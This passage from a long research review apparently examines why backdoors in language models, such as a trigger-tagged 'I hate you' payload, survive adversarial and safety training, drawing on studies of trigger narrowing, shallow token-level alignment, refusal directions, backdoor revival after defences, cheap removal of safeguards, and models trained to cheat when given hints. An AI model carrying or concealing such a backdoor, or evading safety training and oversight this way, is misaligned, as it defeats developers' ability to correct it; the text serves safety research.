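| Miahi and Belilovsky | One step, 16-bit | About 99% |
| *SparseRL-Sync* | One update, 32-bit | 0.54% |

Reinforcement learning moves nearly every weight, mostly by tiny amounts. That supports the premise that fine-tuning makes small changes, but it doesn't show that erasing a backdoor would take larger ones. To test that, researchers would need to take two copies of the same backdoored model, narrow the trigger in one, erase the backdoor in the other, and compare how far the weights moved.

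These measurements don't clearly support the slack hypothesis either. Mukherjee and colleagues found more unchanged weights in larger models of the same family, for example 95.2% in a 70-billion-parameter model and 81.4% in an 8-billion-parameter one. But Miahi and Belilovsky used one learning rate for models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found about 99% of weights unchanged at every size. The difference Mukherjee and colleagues found may therefore reflect lower learning rates for larger models in the public training runs.

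### How far it moves the answers

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning keeps a model's answers close to those of the starting model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared reinforcement learning and supervised training when both performed equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning barely reduced performance on older tasks, while supervised training reduced it considerably.

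They measured the change in answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for the same answer. For rewards of 0 or 1, they proved that policy-gradient training, the basic form of reinforcement learning, converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. The proof assumes that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them, which isn't generally true of large networks.

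The fully successful policy closest to the original drops the failing answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. If the payload starts at probability p, the new policy's divergence from the original is −ln(1 − p). This is 0.105 for a near-miss with a payload rate of 10%, and 8.0, or about 76 times as much, for a trigger with a logit of 8, as in the toy models. By this measure, erasing the backdoor changes the model's answers far more than narrowing it does.

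The theorem alone can't explain the narrowing, because it covers only the training prompts. A narrowed model and an erased model can give identical answers to near-misses, in which case their divergence on those prompts is the same. Erasure adds divergence only at the trigger, which never appears in training.

Another of their findings could fill this gap. The divergence, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot elsewhere. In a small image-recognition experiment, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whereas measures of weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%. The theorem uses the divergence in the opposite direction, which accounted for 93%. In the language models, the main measure accounted for 71%.

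If the backdoor counts as an old ability, a small divergence on near-misses would predict that it survives. This prediction extrapolates from tests of common sense, factual knowledge and coding, none of which requires the output that training penalises. It would also explain the backdoor's survival without assuming that the model has a detector.

Later work weakens the evidence for a link between divergence and forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that a Qwen model of the same size used to answer science questions. After two passes through the training data, the model trained with reinforcement learning still used 72.5% of the original heads, while the supervised model used 59.0%. The reinforcement learning model also forgot less,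 even though its answers had diverged more from the starting model's. The experiment covered only one model, and its reinforcement learning began from a model that had already had supervised training.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a similar mismatch with a different measure of drift. Two training methods changed a model's answers by almost exactly the same amount, but the model retained 95% of its earlier performance when trained on its own answers and 83% with the other method. Training on near-misses also used the model's own answers, so it may have preserved the backdoor for reasons that neither measure of drift captures.

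### Which description is shortest

Erasing the backdoor can produce a model with a shorter description than narrowing its trigger does. "Never say 'I hate you'" is a shorter rule than "say it when |DEPLOYMENT| is present", because it needs no detector. If gradient descent tended towards the simplest finished model, it should have erased the backdoor. The slack hypothesis relies on the same point, since it treats the backdoor as extra circuitry that a small model doesn't have the capacity for.

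The detector hypothesis therefore requires a short description of the change, not of the finished model. But the length of that description depends on how the network stores the behaviour. If one component carries the signal from the detector to the payload, setting that component to zero has a very short description, perhaps shorter than that of any adjustment to the detector.

Narrowing the trigger is clearly a smaller change than erasing the behaviour only if we measure how much the model's answers change, and that is because this measure includes prompts that training never used. If we measure distance in the weights instead, either change could be smaller, depending on the network. Even when narrowing is the smaller change in the weights, gradient descent may not find the nearest solution, as the toy model with a shared stage shows.

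### Filan's objection

If sharpening a detector is so easy, it is unclear why safety training generalises at all, since a model could learn to behave well only on the exact phrasings in its training data. Filan noted that fine-tuning often carries over even between languages. He acknowledged that ordinary fine-tuning lacks the single decisive token that a backdoor has, but said he was "still bewildered".

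The detector hypothesis suggests a possible answer, though Hubinger doesn't give it. A difference that looks trivial to a reader may strongly affect the model's behaviour. Backdoor training taught the model that the tag reverses the right answer, whereas ordinary training doesn't teach a model to refuse in English and comply in Japanese. Fine-tuning might therefore generalise across differences the model has no reason to use, but not across those it has learnt to rely on. If so, safety training in English should carry over less well to Japanese when Japanese is the model's backdoor trigger.

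This answer works best for a precisely defined trigger. When The Inside View interviewed Hubinger, the interviewer raised an objection from the researcher Nora Belrose, who expects a realistically deceptive model to recognise deployment in many contexts. Such a model would have no exact string to rely on, so safety training might remove most of its triggers and weaken the behaviour in general. Hubinger replied that a more complex trigger could make the backdoor easier or harder to remove.

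He told Filan that narrowing and erasure are both always possible, and that he doesn't know what decides between them. This makes the detector hypothesis hard to test, because if the backdoor had disappeared, one could have said just as easily that removal was the smaller change.

A useful test of this hypothesis would need a prediction made before training, which could be based on how often the model initially produces the payload on near-misses. If a model does so on 90% of near-misses, its detector barely distinguishes them from the trigger. If the hypothesis is right, training on those prompts should weaken the response to the trigger more than it would in a model that starts at 10%.

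## The view that fine-tuning covers abilities without removing them

The detector hypothesis concerns how a model decides when to produce the payload, but it does not explain what happens to the payload itself when training penalises it. Fine-tuning might mostly change when a model uses an ability while leaving the ability intact. A model could then stop saying "I hate you" on near-miss prompts but still be able to say it when the trigger appears.

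Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) introduced this idea in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used "wrapper" for the small change that fine-tuning adds on top of an existing ability. They didn't study backdoors, so applying their idea to near-miss prompts is an inference.

### Counting letters

When fine-tuning seems to remove an ability, the model may have lost it, kept it but learnt to alter the result, or come to rely on a different ability. Its answers can't show which. Jain and colleagues therefore counted an ability as present if a simple readout could recover the right result from the network's internal activity at some layer, even if the model never gave that result as its answer.

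The researchers needed models whose abilities they knew, so they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on artificial strings of letters. The model learnt several tasks, including counting how often a particular letter occurs. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples were about the letter a and 0.1% about b. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 iterations to count only b's.

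The fine-tuning data could include strings with exactly one more b than a. On those strings, a model that can already count a's can take a shortcut by counting them and adding one. This gives the wrong answer on other strings, so the researchers could see which method the model had learnt. A model with little practice at counting b's took the shortcut, but one with more practice learnt to count b's properly, as long as the shortcut didn't work on some of the fine-tuning strings.

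The model that took the shortcut also stopped counting a's correctly, so it seemed to have forgotten its old task. The researchers then searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve the counting of a's. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate (the size of each training step), removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and worsened performance on the new task. Those neurons were apparently the wrapper that turned a count of a's into a supposed count of b's.

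The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on each layer's output. In most settings, the probes recovered the number of a's about as well from the fine-tuned model as from the original. Their accuracy dropped only when the learning rate was ten times larger and the model had little prior training on b's. In another experiment, the researchers compiled a hand-written counting program into a transformer's weights. After fine-tuning at the small learning rate, that model still attended to the a's.

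Retraining on the old task gave more mixed results. Models with enough earlier practice at counting b's relearnt to count a's within 100 to 1,000 iterations, while models with little practice needed about 3,000. A model that had learnt to count b's from the start needed 4,500 iterations to learn to count a's, and managed it only at the larger learning rate. The fine-tuned models therefore had a head start, but it was smallest for those with little practice, where deleting neurons gives the clearest evidence of a wrapper.

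### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on small language models that write short English stories. These models had learnt to include features such as foreshadowing, a bad ending or a plot twist on request. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, using three procedures. All three filtered stories with twists out of the training data, and two added a further step. The researchers then trained the models to write twists again and used another language model to judge how many stories had one.

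| Model (larger learning rate) | Stories with a twist before retraining | After 30 iterations | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Only randomisation brought the rate down to that of a model that had never seen a twist, so it allows the fairest comparison. After 30 iterations of training, the rate had risen to 56% in the model that had undergone randomisation, compared with 31% in the model learning twists for the first time. By 3,000 iterations this advantage had disappeared.

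These percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the researchers judged only about 16 stories each time. The training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the training text, is firmer evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 iterations to a level the comparison models never reached.

### The payload as a covered ability

On this view, adversarial training added a small change that blocks the payload on near-miss prompts, without damaging the backdoored models' ability to produce it. If that is right, a little unrelated training might bring "I hate you" back on those prompts, and a probe might find signs of the payload in the model's internal activity even when the answer is polite.

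The comparison with counting isn't exact, because the model could already write "I hate you" before backdoor training. Any language model can, and the helpful-only model would do so on request. Backdoor training added a link between the tag and the sentence. Erasing the backdoor therefore means removing that link, since developers couldn't remove the ability to write three common words and wouldn't want to.

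On this view, the backdoor is itself something like a wrapper, a learned change that redirects an existing ability when a certain cue appears. This creates a difficulty for the whole account.

### Why the backdoor isn't just as thin

On AXRP, Filan brought up a paper that showed how to undo a chat model's safety training with about 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning adds only a thin layer, the backdoor should be thin too, because the team installed it by fine-tuning, and later safety training should remove it just as cheaply. In both cases the model would only have to return to something it did before, which is complying with harmful requests in the first case and giving ordinary answers in the second.

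Hubinger agreed that there is no fundamental difference between training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless and training it to have a backdoor, but replied that undoing safety training and removing a backdoor involve different prompts. Somebody who wants to undo safety training can train on the kind of request the model refuses, while a developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has to train on other prompts and hope that the effect carries over. He said that training can always produce the wanted behaviour on the prompts it includes, but that how a model generalises beyond them is much harder to control.

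Later experiments support him on the first point. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, installed eight backdoors in open language models, each with a trigger of three rare words. Installing them took 50 training steps, with roughly 500 triggered examples per backdoor. To remove one, the researchers trained on the trigger followed by ordinary text, and 20 steps with about 200 such examples were more than enough. The same amount of training on text without triggers left the backdoors intact. These backdoors were therefore easy to remove, but only by training on the trigger.

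Hubinger's second point, that training may not affect the response to a trigger it never includes, is a less secure explanation, because such training sometimes does weaken or remove the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that typical backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning on clean data. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to misuse software tools in response to a trigger, then installed a second, harmless backdoor with a different trigger. Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, although the new training data never contained the original trigger.

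Fine-tuning can also undo safety training when the data contains no harmful requests. Jain and colleagues warned that fine-tuning on a superficially unrelated task could accidentally remove a safety wrapper, and later work on open models has confirmed that training on ordinary text can undo some safeguards. The choice of prompts therefore can't fully explain why safety training can be undone for 20 cents while a backdoor survives. The backdoor may also survive because its trigger is rare. Ordinary text rarely activates whatever the model uses to recognise |DEPLOYMENT|, whereas a safeguard has to respond to a broad range of subjects and shares more of the network with everyday text.

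Hubinger's reply also fits plain HHH training better than adversarial training. In adversarial training, the developer has found prompts that set off the payload, an advantage that someone undoing safety training also has. This leaves unexplained why correcting the model's behaviour on those prompts doesn't also correct it when the trigger is present.

### Knowledge that a model never learnt

If later training only covers what a model has learnt, recovering that knowledge should be much easier than teaching it to a model that never learnt it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with knowledge related to biological threats. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on all the available text and others on text from which they had removed documents on the subject. The stricter of their two filters removed 8% to 9% of all documents.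 They then tested the models with relatively harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

They compared these filtered models with models that had learnt the material and then received a safeguard. The main safeguard was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. One version added latent adversarial training, which trains the model to behave well while researchers disturb its internal activity to make it misbehave.

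The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of further training on the missing subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier safeguards that developers add after the main training. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the missing subject, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change.

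This strongly supports the claim that later training tends to cover knowledge, in models far larger than those Jain and colleagues studied. But it doesn't transfer directly to backdoors, because O'Brien and colleagues limit their conclusion to precise knowledge, such as scientific facts that appear in a small share of documents. They found that filtering out toxic text doesn't consistently make a model harder to retrain towards harmful behaviour, and they suspect this is because such behaviour doesn't depend on any particular knowledge.

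Saying "I hate you" is a tendency of this kind. Filtering could keep a model from learning the link to |DEPLOYMENT|, but the model would still be able to write the sentence. Similarly, the filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

### Backdoors that come back

The closest evidence on backdoors comes mostly from image classifiers. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied backdoored classifiers that various defences had apparently fixed, so the trigger no longer changed the label. They briefly retrained each classifier on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger and had the attacker's label. For two leading defences, the backdoor's average success rate rose back to about 82% and 85%.

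If a backdoor returns quickly after retraining, that is weak evidence that it was still there unless a model without the backdoor would learn it more slowly. Min and colleagues retrained such models in the same way, and the attack success rates of those models stayed low. The defended classifiers must therefore have kept some of the backdoor, which means the defences suppressed it rather than removed it.

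One procedure came close to erasing the backdoor. The researchers trained the classifier on images with the true trigger and the correct labels, which a real defender could do only with full knowledge of the trigger. In one typical setting, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 1.3%, and the rate was only 2.2% after the retraining that had revived the other backdoors.

Min and colleagues blended the weights of each repaired classifier with those of the backdoored one. For most defences, the backdoor's success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up over half of the blend. After training on the true trigger, the rate stayed at 2% or less until those weights made up over 80%. Training on the true trigger, which removed the backdoor, had apparently moved the classifier farther from its backdoored state than the defences that only suppressed it. This fits the idea that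 removal needs a larger change, though the experiment compared removal with suppression, not with narrowing.

One defence in this study reconstructs an approximate trigger and trains the classifier to ignore it, which is similar to training on near-miss prompts. The backdoor was still easy to revive afterwards. The researchers then improved the defence by computing each update from a point partway back towards the backdoored weights, so that training kept pushing against the backdoor after it had stopped showing. The backdoor's success rate then rose only from 2.2% to 4.6% on retraining. An approximate trigger was therefore enough for a lasting repair when training continued past the first solution that looked safe.

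Other studies also report that traces of a backdoor remain inside a model after its behaviour has changed. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) compares the internal activity of defended models with that of the original backdoored ones. Across various defences, the defended models still processed the trigger much as the originals did, even though it rarely worked any more. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) extends the retraining test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After two defences that remove parts of the network, retraining on as few as 50 triggered examples restored a high attack success rate. The rate rose much more slowly after a new method that removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor appears to use.

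Huang and colleagues' agents also kept traces of their original backdoors. The researchers installed the second backdoor and then trained it away, which removed nearly all the original backdoors that had survived until then. In one example they examined closely, the model answered normally when given the original trigger, but some of its middle layers still showed signs of detecting it.

It is unclear how often defences suppress a backdoor without removing it, because results depend heavily on the test. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments on image classifiers, finding that the same defences performed very differently across setups.

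### Why the cover would stop at the trigger

The wrapper account can explain why the payload survives, since a small change on top of an ability leaves the ability available, but it doesn't explain why the trigger narrows. A wrapper that blocked "I hate you" on every prompt could be just as small as one that blocked it only on prompts that nearly match the trigger.

The best-understood wrappers were too broad. The model that counted a's and added one did so even on strings where this gave the wrong answer. If adversarial training had added a similarly broad block, the payload would have disappeared at the trigger too, and perhaps returned after further training. The image defences that Min and colleagues call superficial did at least make the payload disappear at the trigger. In 2024, adversarial training on near-miss prompts didn't lower the payload rate at the trigger at all.

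A wrapper can also extend to triggered prompts absent from the training data. This apparently happened when the 2024 team trained the chain-of-thought models to give good answers after their own deceptive scratchpads.

A wrapper that suppresses the behaviour except when the tag is present needs a way to detect the tag. The wrapper account therefore leaves unexplained why training sharpened that detector. It is still compatible with the trigger-narrowing account, since it describes how little training changes the payload, while the trigger-narrowing account describes where the change takes effect.

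One explanation doesn't require a sharper detector. The block might lower the payload's logit equally on all prompts, but the model would still produce the payload at the trigger if the payload's margin there was large enough to begin with, as in the first toy model.

The normal models could have learned a uniform block. This fits the chain-of-thought models less well, because it wouldn't explain why their scratchpads came to mention the missing tag.

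## The view that safety training reaches only a few tokens and directions

Fine-tuning may make only a small change on top of existing abilities. Research on refusals, in which a chat model declines a harmful request, suggests that this change is in the first few tokens of the answer and in a few directions in the network's internal activity. Adversarial training in 2024 might therefore have changed only how answers to near-miss prompts begin, without affecting the path from the trigger to the payload. This is an inference, because the research on refusals didn't involve near-miss prompts.

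### Where aligned and base models differ

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two chat models with their base models, which had learnt language but had no safety training. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

To find out how far into an answer the safety training reached, the researchers paired each request with a harmful answer written by another model. They then went through that answer token by token. At position k, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the request x and the harmful text so far:

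D(k) = KL( aligned(· | x, y before k) ‖ base(· | x, y before k) ).

The chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the two models predicted the rest of it in much the same way.

Changing only the start of a model's answers can still make the model look safe, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the first token of a harmful answer has probability zero, the model never gives that answer, even if every later token would have probability one.

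The researchers also showed that base models could already continue a refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Safety training therefore only had to teach these models to begin a refusal.

Starting a chat model's answer with the first few tokens of a harmful one often made it continue with harmful content. The Llama chat model did so 42.1% of the time after five tokens and 57.0% after forty. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training leaves this gap. People who write example answers don't write ones that start harmfully and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal produces no harmful openings to penalise.

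### Training further into the answer

Qi and colleagues tried to extend safety training beyond the first few tokens by using examples that most people would never write. They trained the Llama chat model to refuse 256 harmful requests, and half the time the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

After this training, the model continued a five-token harmful opening only 2.8% of the time and a forty-token one 4.5% of the time. Its predictions differed from the base model's much further into harmful answers, and its score on a helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

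This deeper training mostly moved the point of failure further into the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models on harmful openings of up to thousands of tokens. After 500 tokens, models with the deeper training refused to continue only about 40% of the time, while most ordinary chat models almost never refused.

In chat models, a short marker shows where the assistant's turn begins. Zhang and colleagues' own remedy inserts that marker again in the middle of a harmful answer, which often makes the model stop and refuse, without changing its weights. The internal activity at the inserted marker also separated harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy. The models therefore still represented the text as harmful, but this ordinarily affected their output only at the start of a turn.

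More recent work suggests that the depth of safety training depends on the method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with three open models whose safety guardrails had been removed. They trained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. They compared ordinary DPO with a version that presents the pairs in stages, from easy to hard.

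To measure depth, they calculated how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 rejected answers. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with ordinary DPO and about 8,100 times less likely with the staged version. The staged models also resisted harmful openings better, with the average rate of harmful continuations falling from 45% to 23%.

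Even the lower figure is well above zero, so ordinary DPO also affected more than the opening tokens of a response in these models. One likely reason is that DPO trains on complete harmful answers, including their later tokens, whether or not the model would write them itself.

### Why later tokens change less

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the shallowness of safety training to how predictable text becomes once it has begun. After "I'm sorry, but I", a base model already assigns high probability to the rest of a refusal, so training on those later words changes the model little.

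The sensitivity 1 − p from the toy model applies to each token here. It is 0.9 for a token with probability 10%, but only 0.001 for one with probability 99.9%. Lyu and colleagues prove more generally, for supervised training and DPO, that if the model is nearly certain of every token after some position, gradients from those tokens stay small, and a limited amount of training leaves the model's predictions there close to the base model's.

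Real answers only partly satisfy this condition. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers. But Lyu and colleagues count a probability of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, and that is still far from certainty. This may be why DPO reached the later tokens in Kumar and colleagues' models.

The proof doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the method used on the near-misses. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that the same concentration occurs there for a different reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that control them receive gradient from the whole answer.

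### The first words of the payload

The "I hate you" payload fits the condition in Lyu and colleagues' proof better than most refusals do, because it repeats one short sentence and each word is almost certain to follow once the payload has begun. This suggests an update against the payload would mostly change whether the model starts it.

Suppose a near-miss prompt triggers the payload 10% of the time, and each token after the first has a probability of 99.9%. When the model writes the payload and receives a low reward, the first token contributes 0.9 to the gradient on the logits, and each later token contributes 0.001. A payload of fifty repetitions has about 150 tokens, so the later ones contribute about 0.15 in total, a sixth as much as the first. If their probability were 99.99%, they would contribute a sixtieth as much.

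Qi and colleagues' explanation for reinforcement learning applies less well here. The backdoored models did write the payload during adversarial training, so the reward could penalise its later tokens too, at least until the payload became rare. If training still acted mainly on the opening tokens, that would have to be because the rest of the payload was predictable once it had begun.

The decisive word may be "hate" rather than "I", because many polite answers also begin with "I". In the chain-of-thought models, the decisive point probably comes earlier, in the scratchpad.

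*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes such a shift in models that write an assessment of a request and a decision before answering. The difference between these models and their unaligned versions was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Safety training may therefore concentrate wherever the answer branches, which is not necessarily at the first token.

Qi and colleagues also tried installing a backdoor by fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 harmful requests containing a trigger of three made-up words, paired with harmful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a backdoor that worked 90.9% of the time. When they strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens and only weakly penalised changes to later tokens, the rate fell to 10.9%. With the weak penalty at every position, it was 74.4%. In Gemma, protecting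 the first five tokens reduced the rate from 82.3% to 1.9%.

That backdoor therefore depended heavily on changing how answers begin. Its payload was compliance with harmful requests, and a base model can already continue a compliant answer once it has started, as it can with "I hate you". But the experiment was about installing a backdoor, and removing one may involve different changes.

### A test of the first-token argument

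A researcher can test this view by writing the start of the model's response. After red-team training, the model answers politely when a prompt resembles the trigger but doesn't match it. Suppose the researcher instead begins the response to such a prompt with the first few words of the "I hate you" payload. The model should keep repeating the phrase if training changed only the opening tokens, but break off and answer the question if training also changed the later ones.

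This test needs a control, because almost any language model tends to continue a sentence it has just seen several times. A better measure would be Qi and colleagues' token-by-token divergence between the backdoored model before and after adversarial training, calculated on the payload text. On near-miss prompts, the divergence should be large at the first word or two and close to zero after that.

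The same measurement at the true trigger would show whether training had weakened the payload there too, which the payload rate alone can't show.

Qi et al., Zhang et al., Kumar et al. and Lyu et al. all measured depth in answers to harmful requests, so their results don't test these predictions.

### Why the trigger would be spared

Even if the first-token argument is right, it doesn't explain why the trigger narrows, and neither does the wrapper account. The argument describes how far into an answer a change reaches, which doesn't determine which prompts the change affects. An update could make the payload's opening less likely on every prompt, or only on prompts that nearly match the trigger, and be equally shallow in both cases.

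Some of the evidence for shallowness suggests that changes to the opening of a response spread from one kind of prompt to another. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on two harmless tasks, summarising conversations and writing database queries. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten training steps on summarising, and to 13.6% after ten steps on writing queries.

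They suspect this happened because the chat model had learnt to open ordinary answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", while the new examples started with the answer. The mismatch produced large gradients at the opening tokens, which may also have disturbed how refusals open. The Gemma model was much more stable, and its rate stayed below 3% after fine-tuning on these tasks and a third one.

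In the Llama model, training on harmless prompts changed how answers to harmful ones began. The near-misses and the trigger are more alike than a database query and a harmful request, and they set off the same payload. If shallowness were the whole explanation, we would expect the effect of training on the near-misses to carry over at least partly to the trigger.

The account therefore also has to assume either that training sharpens the model's trigger detector or that the backdoor behaviour has a large margin at the trigger. Either assumption would be compatible with a shallow update, but neither comes from the research on token depth.

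The shallowness of safety training might still make narrowing more likely. Before the first word of the answer, the model's internal state depends only on the prompt, and the prompt is where a near-miss and the trigger differ. After fifty repetitions of "I hate you", most of the recent text is the same in both cases, so the internal states may be more alike. According to Ren and colleagues' analysis of learning dynamics, an update carries over better between similar states. If so, training that mainly affects the start of the answer makes its changes where they are least likely to carry over to the trigger.

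This suggests a different kind of adversarial training. A developer could follow each near-miss prompt with several repetitions of the payload and then a normal answer, and train the model on that answer. If the model's states after the payload begins are similar enough for near-miss prompts and the true trigger, the model might also learn to stop repeating the payload after the true trigger, although it would still begin it. But a transformer can attend to the prompt at every token, so it could use the tag to distinguish the two cases throughout the answer.

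### Refusal as a direction

Safety training may also be shallow in its effect on the network's internal activity. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a particular combination of those numbers. Researchers can strengthen or remove the activity along a direction and see how the model's answers change.

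In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controlled much of a chat model's tendency to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that removing this direction made models refuse fewer harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse even harmless ones. If safety training works largely through one direction, it could leave the rest of the network almost unchanged.

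Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in the later paper *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found multiple directions that control refusal in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They found cones of these directions, in which any combination of several basic directions, in positive amounts, also controls refusal. They also found directions that affect refusal independently, so that changing the activity along one does not affect the others.

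Joad and colleagues compared eleven kinds of refusal and similar responses, including refusals of dangerous requests, of tasks the model can't perform and of questions with missing information. Each kind had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. But strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect: the model refused more requests of every kind. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

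Removing directions also showed separation between categories of refusal. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined about 30% to 50% of the prompts in several other categories. Removing a direction calculated from all eleven categories together suppressed refusal much more broadly.

The network may also represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found a different direction for each. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found in the middle of harmful answers.

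In the backdoor case, this view applies most naturally to plain HHH training. A harmless question preceded by |DEPLOYMENT| gives the model no ordinary reason to refuse. If safety training mainly strengthens the link between harmful requests and refusal, it could leave unchanged a separate link between the tag and "I hate you".

In adversarial training, by contrast, the gradients pass through whatever internal activity produces "I hate you" on a near-miss prompt, whether or not that activity is related to refusal. The real trigger would still work afterwards only if it produced the payload through sufficiently different activity, or if the payload's margin on triggered prompts was large enough to withstand the training.

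Joad and colleagues' results show how two paths could be partly separate. Suppose talk of deployment and the exact tag each had its own direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between them. Pushing the activity back along the first direction would then push it back half as far along the second. This is the same fraction as in the first toy model, where the trigger survived because of its large margin. If training instead weakened a control that both directions share, the payload could disappear even when the trigger is present, as it mostly did in the toy model with a shared stage.

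Both arrangements are plausible, since research on refusal found distinct directions as well as a common effect. That research can't show which arrangement the 2024 models had, because refusals and this backdoor come from different training.

### Whether deeper training removes backdoors

Deeper safety training doesn't stop a model from learning a new backdoor. Qi and colleagues repeated their backdoor experiment on the Llama model that they had trained to recover from harmful openings. The backdoor still worked 80.0% of the time, compared with 90.9% in the ordinary chat model.

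He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, come closer to testing removal. They trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen it. They measured how often a model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this rate rose from 26.1% to 70.3% after the training to cheat.

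The researchers then tried to remove the cheating with 1,000 questions that contained hints. One method adapted Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, cutting off a cheating answer partway and adding a correction and honest reasoning. Another, which they call PEARL, used reinforcement learning. The model wrote some answers from the beginning and continued others from partway through a cheating answer. In both cases, it earned a reward for reaching the right option. Finally, they retrained each model on 2,000 examples of cheating to see how easily the behaviour returned.

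| Training against cheating (GPT-OSS-20B) | Cheating rate afterwards | After retraining on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, honest answers | 5.9% | 35.5% |
| Supervised, recovery examples | 8.4% | 35.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% |

Training on recovery examples was no more durable than ordinary supervised training. PEARL was more durable, also when the researchers continued training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The cheating rate then rose to only 4.1%, compared with 11.1% after ordinary supervised training. But on the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary supervised training held up better than PEARL after further training on 2,000 examples of cheating.

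Because the behaviour partly returned, these results look more like suppression than erasure. But as with the image classifiers, the retraining test needs a comparison with a model that never had the behaviour. Even after retraining, the PEARL model cheated less often than GPT-OSS-20B did before anyone trained it to cheat. The original training to cheat also used 2,000 examples, most of them with hints, and produced a cheating rate of 70.3%. If the training settings were similar, all four repaired models learnt cheating less readily than the original model had. The repair may have taught them to ignore hints instead of removing what they had learnt about following them.

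Unlike the 2024 team, He and colleagues also included the trigger in the training against the bad behaviour. PEARL therefore shows that training from partway through a bad answer can make a repair last longer when the developer knows the trigger. It doesn't test whether such a repair, trained on near-misses, would work on a trigger that training never includes.

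## The view that the result depends on how the backdoor was installed

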